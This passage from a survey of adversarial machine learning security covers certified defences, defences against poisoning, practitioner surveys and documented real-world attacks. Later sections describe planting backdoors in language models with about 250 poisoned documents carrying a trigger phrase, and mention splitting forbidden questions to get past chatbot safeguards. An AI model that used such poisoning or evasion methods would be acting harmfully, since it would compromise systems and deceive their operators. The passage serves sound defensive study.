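In addition, most of the defences that failed came without a proof. An attacker can defeat a correctly proven defence only by doing something that the proof's assumptions rule out. NIST lists three kinds of defence against evasion that have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing, and formal verification, in which a program checks every permitted change to an input. The last two provide proofs.

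### What a stated threat model buys

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one with a guarantee. The defender adds random noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every feature, and a share p of the copies gets the winning label in a two-class problem, no change smaller than

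σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

in straight-line distance can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed distance is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The defender has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

For a linear classifier, noise changes the score by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖, so an input with a positive score f(x) keeps its label in a share p = Φ(f(x)/(σ‖w‖)) of the copies. The formula then gives a guaranteed distance of f(x)/‖w‖, which is the distance to the boundary. Smoothing therefore adds nothing to a linear SVM, but it is useful for neural networks, where that distance is hard to calculate.

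The example also shows that the usefulness of a guarantee depends on the threat model. In a spam filter whose features record whether each word is present, adding or removing one word moves an email by a distance of 1, which a guarantee of 0.64 does not cover. Smoothing also certifies only some inputs. NIST notes that all three resilient defences reduce accuracy and require extra computation during training, and it still regards designing models that are both accurate and hard to evade as an open problem.

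Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are pessimistic about the field but defend work on such narrow problems in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a position paper published at a leading machine learning conference in 2026. They write that resistance to small changes was always a simplified substitute for security, necessary but not sufficient, but that it lets researchers measure progress and compare methods. They add that a decade of work has left even this problem largely unsolved, and that a field that cannot solve well-defined problems has little hope of solving vaguer ones.

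This is a defence of threat models as a way to do science, but it does not show that an engineer can choose one that real attackers will stay within. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that it is unclear how the standard threat model for neural networks applies to deployed systems, and that attackers can use methods other than adversarial examples.

### Protecting the system instead of the model

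Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning: Are We There Yet?*, answer the question in their title with no. Besides defences for the learning algorithm, they recommend three measures that any secure computer system might use:

- **Access control.** Only trusted people may change or approve training data. Collecting data at varying times and places also makes it harder for an attacker to supply much of it.
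- **Monitoring.** The operator watches for signs of an attack in order to find its cause quickly.
- **Audit trails.** The system records who supplied or altered each example, so that the operator can exclude an attacker later.

These measures do not require the learner to resist poisoned data. Cinà and colleagues doubt that traditional security is enough on its own, so they regard the measures as a complement to defences in the learner.

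NIST's voluntary guidance takes a similar position. It recommends access controls and records that prove where data came from and that nobody has altered it. Poisoning that makes a model worse overall usually shows up in ordinary performance measures, but an operator would prefer to find it before deployment. Poisoning aimed at a few particular inputs is much harder to notice. Since testing cannot rule out unknown attacks, NIST suggests that organisations may need other measures as well before they trust a model with important decisions. It leaves them to decide how much risk to accept.

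Apruzzese and colleagues give Facebook's spam detection as an example of a system that does not depend on one model. Its first layers block attacks that need many attempts. Deeper layers combine machine learning with other techniques, and few events reach the deep learning models in the last layer. A spammer has to get past every layer, and gets little information about which one caught a message because the system does not respond at once.

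The layers help more if they fail for different reasons. If each of three layers misses 10% of spam and the misses are independent, one spam message in a thousand gets through, but if the same disguise gets past all three, one in ten does.

Rando and colleagues accept that layered defences have protected users, but object that outsiders cannot rigorously test complicated and secret systems. An operator may then mistake a lack of published attacks for security. Access control also has limits when no single organisation controls the data. According to NIST, many large training sets are lists of links to files on other people's servers, so an attacker can change the data without entering the developer's system.

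### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Most attacks in this literature follow a gradient. At a seminar in Germany in July 2022, some participants from industry said that real attackers guess instead. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include researchers from both universities and companies, tried to find out whether this was true.

They first searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning to recognise fake web pages. The detector passes pages it is uncertain about to a human analyst. The group's slides report about 9,000 such pages in July 2022, while NIST's account of the study gives 4,600. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The group picked out 100 that seemed designed to evade the detector. The makers of these pages had used simple tricks such as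 cropping, masking or blurring images. These tricks still worked on a modern system, although security specialists had known about them for decades.

A competition in 2021 gave similar evidence. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winner's attack was better by query count, but a criminal who pays for working hours might prefer the third-place team's faster one.

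Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against more elaborate attacks. Academic researchers seldom consider these costs. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with adversarial machine learning. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time.

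Specialists in network intrusion detection have taken this argument furthest. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is least practical against detectors that are continually retrained. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that an outsider has no access to the detector's gradients and usually cannot query it either. The features also constrain each other, so an attacker cannot set them freely. On this view, the realistic threat is a change made without knowledge of the model, and resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit.

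The phishing study looked only at pages the detector was uncertain about, a gap that bears on its main finding. A page made with the 2013 evasion attack, which keeps lowering the score well past the threshold, would never have reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge on their last slide that they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

Simulated attacks can also be informative when no real attacker would use the same method. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes, measures the effect and keeps the best one. Its own gradient attack does the same search but uses the gradient to narrow down which changes to try. An experimenter who uses gradients may therefore find in minutes a weakness that a patient attacker would find by trial and error.

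### What practitioners report

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations and found that most were not equipped to protect their machine learning systems, detect attacks on them or respond. The organisations feared poisoning attacks most.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever got around their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary security incidents such as hijacked computing power, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

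Three of the five involved evasion, and in two of those, both about self-driving vehicles, the participants doubted that anyone had acted on purpose. The other two involved poisoning. In one, employees of a partner company who labelled training data delayed or sabotaged the work because they felt that automation threatened their jobs. This is the label-flipping attack that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov studied in 2011. Access controls would not have stopped these employees, because they were insiders.

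Another participant described what looked like poisoning but was an accident. A badly configured filter had made one family of malware so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. Operators may therefore find it hard to tell an attack from an ordinary fault, and the survey could have missed some attacks and counted some faults as attacks.

The next survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), covered access instead of incidents. It compared the assumptions in academic papers with the systems of 271 practitioners. For each of the six types of attack it considered, some systems met the necessary conditions. But papers usually assumed that attackers had more access than they do in practice. An outsider could both see the model and submit inputs in only 4.1% of cases. The share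 was 34.6% for attacks that did not require seeing the model.

Many such black-box attacks work by submitting input after input and watching the answers. The survey found that operators tend to allow either very few queries or any number, while most attacks were designed for something in between:

| Queries an outsider may submit | Share of practitioners | Black-box evasion attacks that need this many |
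|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

The mismatch matters less than it seems, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows unlimited queries.

All but a few of the poisoning papers in the comparison let the attacker change at least 10% of the training data, but only 6.6% of practitioners said that outsiders could access their training data directly. This supports the complaint about unrealistic threat models, but the same survey also contains evidence against it. Many practitioners with closed data sets had taken some of the data from public sources, where an attacker could plant examples in advance. Grosse and colleagues estimate that an attack requiring 5% of the data could apply to about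 41% of the systems. That is an upper limit, since no attacker controls everything a company collects from the public, and the survey did not ask what checks companies make. Nearly half of the practitioners also started from a model that somebody else had trained, which gives an attacker a way to compromise the system without touching the company's data.

### Documented attacks

NIST's taxonomy collects attacks that people outside research have carried out. The main cases are these:

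| System | What the attackers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ID.me, a face recognition service for checking identity, 2020 | Wore masks, or used deepfakes or pictures of other people, to claim unemployment benefits | More than 80,000 attempts in six months |
| ID.me, 2022 | One man used wigs and fake driving licences | Part of a $2.5 million fraud, according to prosecutors |
| Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users, 2016 | Taught it offensive statements | Microsoft withdrew it within a day |
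| Gmail's spam filter, around 2016 | Sent millions of emails to mislead its training | Several large attempts to get later malicious mail through |
| VirusTotal, a service that shares malware samples | Submitted many slightly different versions of one ransomware program | Misclassification of that ransomware family |

These incidents show that attacks on learning systems also happen outside laboratories. They support Apruzzese and colleagues' account of the methods, since using a wig to fool a system requires no mathematics. The poisoning cases were quite unlike the 2012 experiment, in which one carefully designed image did the damage, because the attackers on Gmail relied on volume.

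All three poisoned systems kept learning from whatever users sent them. According to the 2023 argument about intrusion detection, frequent retraining protects against evasion. That may be true, but each retraining also gives attackers an opportunity to poison the system. An operator who retrains more often has to check the new data more carefully.

NIST separately lists cases in which researchers evaded commercial products but criminals did not do the same. In one, researchers trained a copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used it to find ways past the original. Biggio and colleagues had tested the same method on PDF detectors in 2013. Attackers probably do more than the publicly known incidents show, because unnoticed attacks never enter a database.

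### Skill, access and automation

AI systems now do much of the security research that used to require a specialist, so defenders can no longer assume, as they reasonably could in 2022, that few criminals are able to carry out an optimised attack. But Apruzzese and colleagues' argument was mainly about cost, and automation makes simple attacks cheaper as well as sophisticated ones. Attackers will switch to sophisticated methods only when simple ones stop working or become the more expensive option.

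The 2026 tests of REPLICANT on Android malware detectors suggest that attacks may come to need little expertise. With no access to the detectors' gradients and at most 20 submissions per app, REPLICANT got nearly all the malware past both linear detectors. Specialists had to write the program, but running it takes much less knowledge.

Many operators also allow enough queries for a 20-query attack. In Grosse and colleagues' 2023 survey, about 29% of practitioners allowed at least 100 queries, and another 15.5% allowed some, but fewer than 100. Most of the practitioners' systems were not malware detectors, so the comparison concerns only the number of queries.

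An AI assistant does little to help an outsider who cannot query an intrusion detector, see its answers or influence its training data. The argument that attackers lack access is therefore holding up better than the argument that they lack skill. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still repeated that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. REPLICANT is an experiment, so it shows what attackers could do but not whether they are doing it.

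Defenders can use the same tools to search for weaknesses before deployment, and they have an advantage because they can give the automated attacker full access to their own model.

### A few hundred documents

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of public text. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model. For a large model, even 0.1% is an impractical amount of text, so poisoning seemed to become harder as models grew.

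Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The training data grew with model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack, known as a backdoor, succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish after the phrase but behaved normally otherwise.

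The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Further experiments showed the same pattern for a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and for one planted in the later training stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In that stage, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

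This seems to conflict with the results on SVMs, where the poisoned *share* of the data usually mattered. The results differ because the attackers' goals differ, and a linear SVM behaves the same way when the goal is a backdoor. Suppose an attacker invents a word that occurs in no clean email and adds it to copies of a spam message, each marked as legitimate. In the formula w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, the clean emails contribute nothing to the new word's weight, because its value in all of them is 0. Each poisoned copy can lower that weight by up to C.

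If C is 1 and the message scores 2.5 without the word, three copies give the word a weight of −3, as long as the clean emails keep the other weights fixed. Adding the word lowers the message's score to −0.5, and it gets through. Three copies are enough whether there are a thousand clean emails or a million. An attacker who wants to raise the error on ordinary mail has to outweigh the clean examples, but no clean example counteracts the backdoor. The engineer can make the attack harder by lowering C as the dataset grows, but the model may then fit rare but genuine signs of spam less well.

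Certifying a model against poisoning is also difficult when an attack needs a constant number of documents. Under the partition-and-vote defence, a prediction needs a lead of about 500 votes to withstand 250 added documents, so the defender must train at least 500 separate models. Splitting the largest training set in Souly and colleagues' experiments, 260 billion tokens, into 500 parts leaves 520 million tokens each. At 20 tokens per parameter, each part is enough for a model of 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion, so the voting models would be too weak to replace the original.

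Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into a usable assistant. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the English-to-German backdoor. The behaviours they planted were simple, and more complicated ones may take more poison. Their largest model is small by current standards, though nothing in the trend suggests that the number of poisoned documents needed would start to rise with model size. Because the attacker moves first, the defender can inspect both the data and the finished model. But Draganov and colleagues found that poison can survive filtering, so inspecting the data alone may not be enough.

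### Where the comparison with older detectors breaks down

Several lessons from spam and malware detection carry over. Outsiders supply part of the training data, a defence that beats known attacks may fail against one designed for it, and a good average result is poor evidence about the worst case. Rando and colleagues argue that in other respects language models make the problem harder to define, to solve and to evaluate:

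| | SVM-based detector | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a successful attack | A wrong label | Harmful output, which a person or another model has to judge |
| Usual limit on the attacker | A number of changed words, or a distance | Often none |
| How researchers find strong attacks | Follow the gradient | Often by hand, since gradients give poor guidance on text |
| Training | One stage, cheap to repeat | Several stages, and a single run can cost millions of dollars |

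The first row affects all the others. The poisoning attacks of 2012 and 2015 worked by maximising a loss, and the certificates prove that a label cannot change. Nobody has a formula for "harmful", so neither method carries over directly. Researchers often ask another language model to judge the output, but that judge makes mistakes and can also be attacked. A defence may also look effective only because it filters out the same things the judge would have flagged.

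The cost of training affects poisoning research in particular, because measuring the damage requires a comparison model trained on clean data. Training an SVM takes seconds, but almost no one can afford to train a leading language model, so researchers study smaller models and have to assume that their results hold for larger ones. Companies also change their models without notice, and an attack that worked last month may fail for reasons outsiders cannot discover.

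Rando and colleagues' claim that people find stronger attacks than automated methods do is the one most likely to be out of date, because it is based on work from 2024 and AI systems have become much more capable since then. If automated search now does better, both attackers and evaluators benefit, and one of the three difficulties becomes smaller.

Rando and colleagues also discuss the opposite view, that the problems only look harder because researchers have moved from artificial exercises to real threats. They partly agree, because showing that a deployed model can cause harm is useful even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. But they want researchers to say whether a paper is about a practical danger or about scientific understanding, because the two need different standards of evidence.

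Language models might be easier to protect than image classifiers in one respect. A classifier has to recognise a cat in every picture of a cat, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs. Rando and colleagues reply that a person can split a forbidden question into parts that each look innocent, so even this simpler goal is hard to specify.

They also acknowledge that newer models are generally harder to attack than older ones, but they argue that this is an improvement in the average case and that the worst case has barely changed. The average case matters most for a spam filter, since one missed message does little harm, but a rare failure is much more serious in a model with dangerous capabilities.
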